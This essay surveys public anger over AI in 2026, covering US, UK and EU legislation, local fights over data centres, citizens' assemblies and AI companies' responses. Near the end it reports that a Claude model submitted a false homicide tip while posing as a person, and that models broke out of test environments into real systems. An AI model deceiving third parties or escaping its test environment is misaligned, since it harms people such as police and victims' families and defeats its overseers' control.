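Under the oversight proposed in the original FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would publish safety plans, submit to outside audits and report critical incidents to a new under secretary of commerce, according to *What They're Saying* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The act used the same threshold as California, 10²⁶ calculations.

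The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think that could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research, in which AI systems improve their successors without people. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Maloy, the only Republican sponsor, stresses clear rules and room for states to set their own safeguards.

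None of the three bills is close to becoming law. Any bill not passed by early January lapses with the current Congress, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will then have control, but they will still need Republican support because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Concessions to one side can also lose votes on the other. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined her new version.

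The Trump administration has begun to control releases without a law. Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. OpenAI limited the launch of its model GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it widely only after officials agreed in July, according to the Center for American Progress. A White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December.

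That is more than Congress has achieved, and the president, who calls AI takeover a hoax, presumably acted under some pressure. But he or the next president could end it in a day. People outside government can't tell what standard a model has to meet, and they have no formal way to object if officials approve a dangerous one. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), senators told the administration that a rigorous and predictable process "requires a statutory framework".

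### Britain and the European Union

In Britain the obstacle is the government. In the surveys described earlier, 85% of British people wanted stronger laws, and Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models. It won a large majority, so it could have passed a bill quickly. But ministers put the bill off in 2025, partly to see what the new Trump administration would do, and it has stalled since. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but companies give it access voluntarily. A British government with a majority controls most of Parliament's time, so supporters have few ways to advance a bill that ministers don't want.

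The European Union (EU) got much further, largely because it had a proposal ready. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators then added rules for general-purpose models. The act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. Developers of the most powerful models have had duties to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

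The delays affect another part of the act, the rules on "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing. Those rules were due in August 2026 for most such systems. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Governments and the European Parliament backed a delay, officially because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Politics may have played a part too, since missing standards give opponents of the act a respectable reason to ask for more time. A month before the Commission's proposal, Tran wrote that lobbying by large technology companies, resistance from member states and American trade pressure had already diluted the act.

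The delayed rules are the ones a person is most likely to need, for example when software rejects her job application. She may have heard that Europe passed the world's first comprehensive AI law and still find that it won't help her for another year or more.

### Laws made in anger and laws made late

Some people fear that public anger will produce bad laws. A LabourList writer expects pressure to make AI policy more reactive as politicians chase the public mood. Britain's Dangerous Dogs Act of 1991 is a standard warning. Parliament rushed it through after several savage attacks, banning a few types of dog identified largely by their appearance. Hospital admissions for dog bites kept rising for decades.

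McGuire thinks delay makes a bad law more likely. He predicts that pressure will build the longer Congress waits, until legislators respond to a crisis with a hasty law that hurts the industry without protecting the public. Congress failed to agree on a text in September, which shows how little it would have had ready if something worse had happened.

California's privacy law suggests that a rushed vote matters less than how much work precedes it. Legislators passed the law in a week, but Mactaggart had spent about two years on the ideas, and they could correct mistakes before it took effect. In the seven weeks between the FRONTIER Act's draft and the bill, its sponsors narrowed the pre-emption clause and tightened the rules on audits. "This wasn't a panic bill scribbled over a weekend," said Daniel Parshall, who runs a small policy institute. Trahan's office chose which comments to publish,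 but the bill does differ from the draft.

In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting leaves people exposed. They defend SB 53 as a way out of this dilemma because it makes companies disclose evidence that legislators can use to write better rules later. They are not neutral, since one of them helped lead the expert group behind the law and now works at Anthropic. Even so, a duty to report incidents does little harm if the danger turns out to be small, and it is easy to repeal. A permanent ban or a long override of state laws is harder to undo and deserves more caution.

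Passing a modest law can also give legislators an excuse not to pass a stronger one. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft federal bill Anthropic had circulated could forestall stronger rules. One safeguard is to require legislators to revisit the law, for example by making it expire after three years unless they renew or replace it.

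Delay could make violence more likely if it makes people feel ignored, because surveys link anger to approval of violence among people who feel that way. Nobody has tested whether slow legislation has this effect, and people waiting for a federal law can still vote, lobby their state or fight a data centre at the town council. Pre-empting state laws without replacing them would do more damage than delay, because it would take away laws people had already won. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a non-profit that works on auditing, asked the FRONTIER Act's sponsors to leave state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. That would avoid the worst of the problem with few drawbacks.

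### What makes a law more than symbolic?

A law can calm the public without changing what companies do. One can judge whether it does more by looking at what it requires a company to do, by when, who checks, and what happens if the company refuses.

An AI law has to give companies duties specific enough that they could fail to meet them. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety plan and follow it, but largely lets the company decide what the plan contains, so a company could comply easily by writing an undemanding one. The SAFE AI Act would prevent this by having the government set the standards.

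Deadlines matter more than usual because AI changes so fast. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could halt a dangerous model almost immediately, but most other measures wouldn't start for 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem. Eighteen months before December 2026, no state had a frontier AI law.

Without inspectors, the authorities depend on what companies choose to tell them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that a proposed rule requiring an assessment before each release would constrain companies only as far as the responsible agency had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggested that, with about five frontier companies to assess, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a forum post from August, similarly argues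 that the original bill did little to set up the new office, which would have had to license auditors, write rules for their reports, review confidential incident reports and advise on emergency orders.

Penalties have to be large enough to matter to a rich company. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.01% of revenue, and New York's maximum for a repeat violation is 0.03%. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $300 million for this company. Fines for several violations would add up, and bad publicity may cost more than any fine, but the state fines alone are close to an ordinary business expense. Liability could cost the company far more because courts would base damages on the harm done, though victims would first have to prove that its model caused the harm.

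## Does giving people a say settle conflicts over AI?

The surveys on anger and violence don't show whether people who feel ignored never got a hearing or got one and lost. If people are angry because they lost, better hearings won't help much. Data centres are the best place to look for an answer, because residents and their councils can often block them.

### What people have against data centres

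In March 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, 48% of them strongly, according to Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*. Only 53% opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition has kept growing since. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* puts it at 61% in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. (Annenberg lets people answer "neither", which may be why its figures are lower than Gallup's.)

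Over those months, people's expectations of AI and their wish for more regulation barely changed. Heavy users of AI are more hopeful about the technology, but 60% of them opposed local data centres, compared with 64% of people who never use it. So the growing opposition seems to be more about the buildings than about AI.

When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons, half mentioned resource use, including 18% who named water and 18% who named energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth worried about traffic, lost land and other effects on local life, and a similar share worried about money, including higher bills. Most supporters hoped for jobs.

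The worry about bills comes from how electricity companies recover their costs. A data centre planned near Boyce, a Louisiana town of about 1,000 people, will draw 300 megawatts in its first phase, enough for roughly 200,000 homes on a summer day. A utility may have to build power lines and generators for a customer that large. Unless the regulator prevents it, households may pay part of the cost, and they could pay more if the data centre closes early. Water use depends on the cooling system, since some systems evaporate water while closed-loop systems reuse it.

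Tax breaks for data centres annoy people because the centres employ few workers once built. The developer at Boyce expects a $3.6 billion project to create 200 permanent jobs, or one for every $18 million invested.

Industry supporters sometimes suggest that opponents have nothing at stake. Fortune (2026) cites a consultancy's finding that only 8% of opponents live near a data centre. That figure is hard to interpret unless we know what share of all Americans live near one. If that share is also about 8%, neighbours are as likely to be opposed as anyone else.

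### Who decides, and when residents find out

A developer usually needs several approvals to build a data centre. The town or county decides whether the land can be used for one, often by voting on a zoning change after a public hearing. A state commission may have to approve a special contract with the electricity company. Local or state bodies decide on tax breaks. Residents can win at one stage and lose at the next.

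They also tend to come late, when there may be little left to change. In *Residents and officials feeling powerless in Michigan data center fights* (Bridge Michigan, 2026), the planning researcher Sarah Mills said that the public in Michigan generally gets involved only after a developer has designed a project and applied for permission.

Confidentiality agreements cause further delay. Two researchers in Virginia requested records from every locality with a proposed or existing data centre and found that 25 of 31 localities had signed at least one such agreement, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*.

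Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) describes two Louisiana projects that show the difference openness can make. Near Boyce, at least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal signed confidentiality agreements. The board approved the project in April 2026 at a public meeting with little discussion, and the state announced it in May. At a town hall in June, officials said an environmental study had found negligible effects, then admitted they would not publish it, and the crowd booed.

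Kenny Havard, the president of West Feliciana Parish, refused to sign a confidentiality agreement for a $10 billion data centre. The parish put the land appraisals, the water and power agreements and the final contract on its website. Residents still worry about water, noise and tax incentives, but they can check what their officials agreed to. Nobody has measured how angry people are in either place, so the comparison is only suggestive.

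The developer at Boyce, Applied Digital, has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Its shares trade publicly, so an official who knew about an unannounced project could break insider trading rules without realising it. But that doesn't explain why nobody could see the environmental study a month after the announcement. The company's chief executive, Wes Cummins, says he would love to do without the agreements because secrecy "just feels sneaky to people".

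### How Saline Township lost

The board of Saline Township, a farming community of about 2,200 people, sided with residents who opposed a data centre but couldn't stop it. On 10 September 2025 the board voted 4–1 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland. Two days later the developer, Related Digital, and the landowners sued.

They relied on Michigan's ban on exclusionary zoning, which stops a local government from shutting out a lawful land use when there is a demonstrated need for it. Such laws originally targeted wealthy areas that used zoning to keep out poorer people and minorities. Saline had an industrial zoning category that would have allowed a data centre, but had assigned no land to it.

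The township's lawyer warned residents that the plaintiffs might add a claim for damages. According to Planet Detroit (2025), he said another Michigan township had recently been ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, though he called such outcomes rare. An award that size would have been about $23,000 for each person in Saline. In October, after two hours behind closed doors, the board voted 4–1 to settle. The township's supervisor, James Marion, who cast the only vote against settling, told Inside Climate News, "I think the data center pushed us too fast" (*Data Center Developer Takes a Small Michigan Farming Community to Court*).

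The terms addressed several complaints residents had raised. Related Digital agreed to build on only 250 acres, limit water use and noise, and restore the land if the data centre closes. It promised $14 million in one-off payments for fire services, farmland and community projects, plus at least $1.6 million a year to the township and $8 million a year to local schools. But residents had no part in negotiating the deal, and most had not wanted a data centre at all.

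They then tried other channels, with little success. In December the state's utility regulator approved the power contracts without a contested hearing, in which outside groups could have demanded documents and given evidence. The state's attorney general, Dana Nessel, complained in *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE's Application* (2025) that it did so after receiving more than 5,500 public comments. According to Davidson (2026), the regulator's spokesperson said the order contained the strongest consumer protections of any such contract in the country. Residents could not fully judge that claim because parts of the published contracts were blacked out.

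In January 2026 the board changed the zoning map to industrial, then changed it back two weeks later. The township's attorney said the settlement allowed the data centre without any rezoning. Residents could force a referendum only on a rezoning, so they had nothing to vote on. Kathryn Haushalter, a resident quoted in ClickOnDetroit's *Saline Township residents frustrated after zoning vote blocks referendum* (2026), asked, "What are we expected to do? Just shrug, shut up, and take it?" A judge later refused to let her intervene in the settlement, according to Planet Detroit.

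The settlement also obliged the board to approve a tax break. Oracle, which will use the site with OpenAI, asked for a 50% reduction for 12 years, based on a valuation of $43 billion. The board instead used the settlement's figure of $4.8 billion, which made the tax break much smaller. It also added a clause letting authorities reclaim the money if the project doesn't deliver what was promised, according to Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026). This gain came after residents objected at a meeting the week before.

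By then an attempt to recall several board members had failed, and the treasurer had resigned over death threats. There were also signs of healthier politics. Tom Hammond, Marion's successor, told Bridge Michigan that meetings that once drew a handful of people now sometimes draw dozens. In August, Nessel was still challenging the power contracts in the state Court of Appeals, and a resident had taken the tax break to the state tax commission.

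Saline's residents therefore had plenty of chances to speak, through meetings, a comment period, a recall campaign and the courts. But the one vote that went their way stood for about five weeks, and almost nothing they said afterwards could stop the project. In late September 2026, with construction under way, an Oracle executive said she hoped to "continue this dialogue", according to WJR's *Oracle Details Benefits, Resource Plans for Saline Data Center Project* (2026).

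### Do people accept losing if the process is fair?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1970s. In a well-known 1990 experiment, Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley gave students a scheduling task with a target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter chose the target, some could speak only after hearing that it was final, and others had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the process fairest, but even those who spoke after the decision thought it fairer than those with no say did.

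Lind's experiment is weak evidence that an empty hearing is enough, because the stakes were tiny and the students had no history with the experimenter. Another psychologist, Robert Folger, found in the 1970s that having a say can backfire. Saline looks more like his experiment than Lind's. In Folger's, people who spoke up and kept getting unfair results could end up more resentful than people nobody had asked.

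People can also feel that a process was fair without accepting the decision. The political scientist Peter Esaiasson and three colleagues tested acceptance directly in a large number of experiments, reported in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019). Fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but getting the result they wanted mattered far more. If this holds for data centres, most opponents will not be happy to live beside one, however well the hearing is run.

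Research on wind farms is more encouraging. In *Reconsidering Barriers to Wind Power Projects* (2018), Jeremy Firestone and colleagues analysed a national survey of Americans living near wind turbines. People were more likely to call the planning process fair if they thought the community could influence the outcome and, above all, if they thought the developer had been open with them. Those who thought the process was fair also liked the wind farm more. But people who like their wind farm may remember the planning more kindly, so the survey can't show that openness increased support.

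On this evidence, the best reason to consult people early is that they can still change the plan. A developer who hears about noise concerns before choosing a site can build farther from houses, so fewer people have to accept a loss.

### When voters decide for themselves

Opposition to data centres grew quickly in early 2026. The research firm Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 (Fortune, 2026) and 833 across 49 states by the end of March (Data Center Watch, 2026). In that quarter, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion, roughly as much as in all of 2025. Developers may still build the delayed projects, so this total overstates what opponents have stopped for good.

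On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They took the more restrictive side in 40, as Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports:

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, such as on large sites only | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
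| Advisory vote against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Advisory vote in favour of data centres | 7 | Failed |
| Rezoning or other approval for data centres | 6 | Failed |
| Review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Harwood was the industry's only win. Nine of the 41 measures were advisory, so officials may ignore them. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that about 77% of all votes went against data centres and that citizens had started more than half of the measures. Measures like these tend to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised, so the results aren't nationally representative, though 77% is close to Gallup's 71%.

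Ohio had 21 of the measures. Voters in Piqua, a small city there, banned data centres and removed three city commissioners on the same day (Ali, 2026, *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners*). Removing officials is a much less precise way to express a view on a project than voting on it directly. In Michigan, at least 28 officials in eight communities faced recall campaigns over data centres. Only one, Elaine Ferris of Mason, ended up on the November ballot, and she says the vote that angered people was meant to protect the city from data centres. A ballot question about the project itself would have been clearer, and fairer to her.

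The November votes let residents decide without having to threaten anyone. But they are a poor test of whether a vote settles a conflict, because the opponents won nearly everywhere. The harder test will come when a town narrowly approves a data centre and the losing side has to live next to it.

### Bans, pauses, power bills and contracts

Local governments have four main remedies, and each deals with a different part of the complaint.

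| Remedy | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Whether a data centre goes up in that town | Lawsuits, and what the next town does |
| Moratorium | Whether anything happens this year | What the rules will be afterwards |
| Rules on who pays for power | Whether households subsidise the project | Noise, water, land and secrecy |
| Benefit agreement | What the town gets in return | Whether residents wanted the project |

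A ban gives opponents what they asked for if it survives in court, which depends on state law. Saline's case suggests that a total ban would be a legal risk for a Michigan township. Bans also stop projects that residents might have accepted on better terms.

A moratorium is a temporary halt, usually to give officials time to write rules. The Bipartisan Policy Center had identified 54 local moratoria by late July 2026, according to S&P Global. Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) reports that the National League of Cities found 76 local governments that had attempted a moratorium or ban, most of them successfully. The earlier figure of more than 500 towns presumably includes much milder restrictions.

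New York went further in July, with the first statewide moratorium on large data centers. Hughes (2026) reports in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State* that the legislature had passed a bill for a one-year pause, but Governor Kathy Hochul acted on her own instead. The state is meant to use the year to write guidelines protecting residents and the environment. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) argues that a pause works only if officials use it to gather and publish data and bring residents and companies together, because otherwise the same dispute will resume a year later.

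Rules on power costs are the most precise remedy. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved a rule requiring large new data centres served by the electricity company AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts and uses 40 pays for 85, which leaves other customers much less exposed to the costs if its plans fall through. After the rule, developers' requests to AEP Ohio fell from about 30 gigawatts to about 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

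The rule didn't end the conflict, though. Ohio still had more ballot measures than any other state, and in October 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). The rule covers only one company's customers, and many voters may never have heard of it. It also doesn't address noise or farmland, and neither do companies' own pledges to pay for their power.

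Benefit agreements are contracts in which a developer promises a community money, limits on noise and water use, or other things in return for hosting a project. *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes a search that took months and turned up some of the eight only through public records requests. Only the agreement in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was complete and publicly posted when FAS wrote. That agreement covers water, energy, noise and the closure of the site, but often leaves the details for the developers to propose later.

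FAS also points out that officials can negotiate a contract with less public comment than passing a local law requires. A benefit agreement can therefore repeat the secrecy that angered people, and residents may see the money as a bribe. Agreements probably work best when residents help choose the terms and the town can reclaim tax breaks if the developer doesn't deliver, as Saline can. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a similar safeguard in November, requiring the largest data centres to offer financial guarantees before they get certain tax incentives.

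### Do local vetoes just move the problem?

Even a perfect local process can't stop a company that loses in one town from building in another. Large American technology companies plan to invest a record $725 billion this year, mostly in data centres, according to Fortune. "The real question isn't whether data centers will be built, they will be," Robert Montejo, a lawyer for developers, told S&P Global. Moving a data centre to another town also wouldn't reassure people who worry that AI could cause human extinction.

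Vetoes may also push projects towards places less able to resist. Mahoney reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of color, and that Black-led groups in Memphis were fighting pollution from a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI before opposition spread nationwide. If only well-organised towns can refuse, the harms will fall on everyone else. Statewide rules, such as minimum standards for noise and power costs, would reduce that unfairness.

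One reply is that residents have a right to decide about their own surroundings, whatever happens to AI. A family kept awake by cooling fans has good reason to object, even if moving the fans does nothing for human survival. Local decisions can also calm the kind of dispute behind half of the incidents described earlier.

A stronger claim is that enough local refusals would slow AI itself, but nobody has shown that local opposition has delayed a frontier model. Building in a second-choice location takes more time and money, and a shortage of computing power could hold back the whole industry. But a company short of data centres could still give its most advanced models priority at the ones it has and cut back elsewhere.

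Some politicians want to connect the two issues by law. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to halt construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI, according to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*. That would turn opposition to data centres into pressure for safety rules. It could also backfire, since Congress might satisfy most opponents with a law on electricity bills. The Annenberg figures suggest this is a real danger, because opposition to data centres rose by 12 points while demand for AI regulation did not change.

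### Asking the public about AI itself

People who want a say over AI models, not just buildings, have mostly had to rely on invitations from companies and governments. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a representative group, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. A citizens' assembly is usually smaller, meets for longer and writes recommendations. Some companies have used simpler online consultations.

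| Exercise | Who took part | What they concluded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | AI should be objective, impartial and accessible to disabled people | An experimental model, and one new principle for Claude |
| Community Forum, Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the US | Chatbots may seem human and remember past conversations if users know | No binding commitment |
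| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people | A set of messages on how the EU should handle AI | Advice to ministers, after the EU had agreed its AI Act |
| Taiwan's assembly on online information, 2024 | About 450 people | Platforms should verify advertisers and answer for scam advertisements | A law passed within months |
| OpenAI's collective alignment survey, 2025 | About 1,000 people in several countries | Mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules for its models | OpenAI changed some rules and left others |

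Anthropic's experiment was the first to train a large language model on principles the public had helped to write. Participants voted on short rules for a chatbot and proposed their own. They cast about 38,000 votes on more than 1,100 statements. Researchers turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training. About half of it overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The model trained on the public constitution performed as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics and showed less social bias.

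Little of this public input reached Anthropic's product. In 2024 the company added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff. OpenAI's later survey went further in that it started from the company's actual rules and led to published changes, though OpenAI decided which changes to accept.

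The three company exercises also asked how a chatbot should behave, not whether the company should build a more powerful one. People who fear losing control of AI get no say over that risk when they vote on whether chatbots should sound human.

Taiwan's assembly had the clearest effect. Fake advertisements using celebrities' faces had become a national nuisance, and the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers to recruit participants, who met online in March 2024 in groups of about ten. By July the legislature had passed a law that required platforms to verify advertisers and allowed penalties for platforms that left fraudulent advertisements up. The assembly may have sped up a law that was coming anyway, since ministers already wanted to act and few people defend scams. Still, the government did act after consulting the public on a decision it was ready to make.

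The French government promised citizens more say over climate policy than it gave them. After the "yellow vest" protests against a fuel tax in 2018, President Emmanuel Macron set up a convention of 150 randomly chosen citizens to find fair ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions. He promised to put their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to carry them out by regulation. The convention met for nine months and made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three at once, and ministers and parliament weakened many others.

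The resulting law included real measures, such as limits on short domestic flights and on renting out badly insulated homes. But when members met in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10. Members had trusted the government enough to give up their weekends, and its response turned many of them into critics.

Rejecting a citizens' panel's advice can lower political support even among people who weren't on the panel. In *Can the Use of Minipublics Backfire?*, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere (2023) report an experiment in which 3,102 people in Belgium read about a political decision made with or without a citizens' panel. Compared with having no panel, political support was higher if the government adopted all of the panel's advice and lower if it rejected the advice. The decisions were imaginary, so the size of the effect in real life is uncertain.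 The result suggests that if a government doesn't intend to act on a panel's advice, it would do better not to convene one.

Governments can promise a proper reply to a panel's recommendations, but not to accept whatever it recommends, because elected representatives have to answer for the decision. In the German-speaking region of Belgium, which set up a permanent citizens' council in 2019, parliament has to debate each assembly's recommendations and give reasons for any it rejects. An AI company could make a similar commitment before it consults anyone, by naming the decision that is still open, the date by which it will reply and the person who will sign the reply.

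## What can AI companies do to answer public fear?

Few Americans trust the leaders of AI companies, so their promises won't reassure many people unless somebody else can check them. Some of the main things a company can offer are much easier to check than others.

| What the company does | Who can check it now |
|---|---|
| Says how dangerous its models are | Outside evaluators, if the company lets them in |
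| Reports incidents | State officials for the gravest incidents, otherwise hardly anyone |
| Pays for power and local costs | Utility regulators, once the promise is in a contract or rule |
| Helps displaced workers | Hardly anyone |
| Gives the public a share of its value | Mostly its own board |
| Supports binding rules | Anyone who reads its lobbying and election filings, which are incomplete |

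### Saying how dangerous the models are

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its November 2026 public offering that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". American investors can sue over a misleading prospectus, so a company has a stronger reason to be accurate there than in a blog post. But the law protects people who buy shares, not others affected by the technology, and it encourages companies to list every danger they can think of.

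Outside evaluators give the public a better check than a company's own reports. In October the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of catastrophe from its models acting against their makers' intentions. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate" to confidently rule out the problem. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

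Candour about AI's risks seems to make people believe the warning but not trust the person giving it. Most Americans don't dismiss AI leaders' warnings as a marketing stunt, even though nearly half have no trust at all in those leaders. Research on advertising supports a similar conclusion. In 1999, the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe pooled earlier experiments and found that advertisers who admitted a product's drawbacks seemed more credible but were no more persuasive. Nobody appears to have tested whether an AI company gains trust by admitting its risks.

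A warning can also mislead people about what the company will do. In June, Anthropic published an essay on AI that improves itself. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company wanted all leading labs, including its own, to be ready to slow down together if AI starts designing its own replacements. Fortune (2026) described the essay as "urging an industrywide pause". Someone who read only Fortune's account might have expected Anthropic to stop and felt cheated when it released its next model. Companies could avoid this by stating what they themselves will do and under what conditions.

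### The false tip in Philadelphia

Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July 2026 Anthropic was using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip, posing as a person who might know something about a case. The tip was marked as spam, so the practical harm was small.

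Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October, according to CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Two days later it published a report on this and other unintended actions on real websites, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay (in fact 81 days) in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and reminded the company that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

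The complaint is fair even though the tip did little damage. A detective could have spent days on it. Only the police could judge whether it had affected a case, and they couldn't do that without knowing where the tip came from.

To detect incidents sooner, a company has to review its models' actions promptly after each test, particularly when a test can reach the open internet. It also needs a reporting deadline that starts when an employee finds the problem, such as three days to tell whoever was affected, with the full explanation to follow. California's 15-day deadline probably wouldn't have helped, because it applies only to critical safety incidents, and a false tip caught as spam is unlikely to qualify.

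Hospitals provide some evidence that organizations benefit from disclosing mistakes quickly. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims then fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters. The study had no control group, and claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan. The hospitals also compensated patients, which an AI company does not do for the people it harms if it only publishes a report.

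In the short run, disclosure can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. Anthropic's admission led to headlines such as Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026), while a company that kept quiet about a similar incident would have had no bad press. This is a good argument for legally requiring every company to report such incidents.

How a company explains an incident also matters. Fortune (2026) reports that over the summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Anthropic then told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", meaning a fault in the test setup, and not as evidence that the models had the wrong goals. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026),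 the company later retreated from that explanation. It would not have had to retreat if it had said at first that it didn't yet know the cause.

### Why better messages won't lower a power bill

A company can correct a false belief by explaining the facts. But if a data centre has raised a family's electricity bill by $20 a month, the family isn't mistaken, and an advertisement about AI curing diseases doesn't address their complaint. Liking the technology doesn't remove the objection either, since heavy users of AI oppose local data centres almost as often as people who never use it.

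The same is true of complaints about who holds power. Most British people, for example, think AI will mainly benefit the rich. A "we are listening" campaign leaves the same people making the decisions and collecting the profits. It could even make people more resentful, as happened in Folger's experiment.

Some companies have responded with financial commitments. In January 2026 Microsoft said it would pay electricity rates high enough to cover the cost of serving its data centres, and would not ask towns to reduce its property taxes. Anthropic promised in February to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. Oracle, by contrast, asked Saline Township for a large tax break.

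These promises haven't visibly calmed people. Local opposition in the Annenberg survey kept rising until the summer, after both companies had made their pledges. It might have risen further without the pledges, and many respondents had probably never heard of them. Residents also have trouble checking whether a company is keeping its word, because the contracts are often partly secret. A company that intends to keep its promises could publish the contract and ask the state's regulator to make the terms binding. Ohio's rule on paying for reserved power suggests that binding terms can change what developers do.

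### Helping people who lose their jobs

Anthropic has committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, and says in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that "bolder approaches may be needed". Split among a million displaced workers, the money would come to $200 each, so it can pay for research and trials but can't replace lost wages.

Trials of retraining are worth paying for because some kinds work much better than others. Lawrence Katz and colleagues (2022) reviewed randomised trials of American programmes that screen applicants and train them for jobs in growing industries. Participants' earnings rose by 14% to 39% in the year after training. The screening contributes to these gains, though, so a 55-year-old translator who has to start again may benefit less.

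There is also some evidence that compensation reduces political anger. In *Costly Jobs* (2011), the political scientist Yotam Margalit studied American layoffs caused by foreign trade. The president's party lost votes where trade had eliminated jobs, but it lost fewer where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Workers who lose jobs to AI might react similarly, although they may blame a company instead of a president.

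An AI company usually can't identify the workers who lose their jobs to its products. If an insurer replaces 300 claims handlers with a chatbot, the insurer knows who they are, but the chatbot's maker doesn't. The insurer may also say it was cutting costs anyway. AI companies could tell governments where their customers are automating work and support taxes to pay for help, but a public programme is better placed to find the people who need it.

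### Giving the public a share

On 18 October Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund if its shareholders agreed. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Possible uses include large donations to charities and direct payments to groups of people. The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. With these pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations, about 20% of the company's shares would go to the public good, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026).

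By late November the stock market valued Anthropic at around $1 trillion, so a gift of 5% of the company would be worth $50 billion. Divided among all Americans, that would be a one-time payment of about $150 each.

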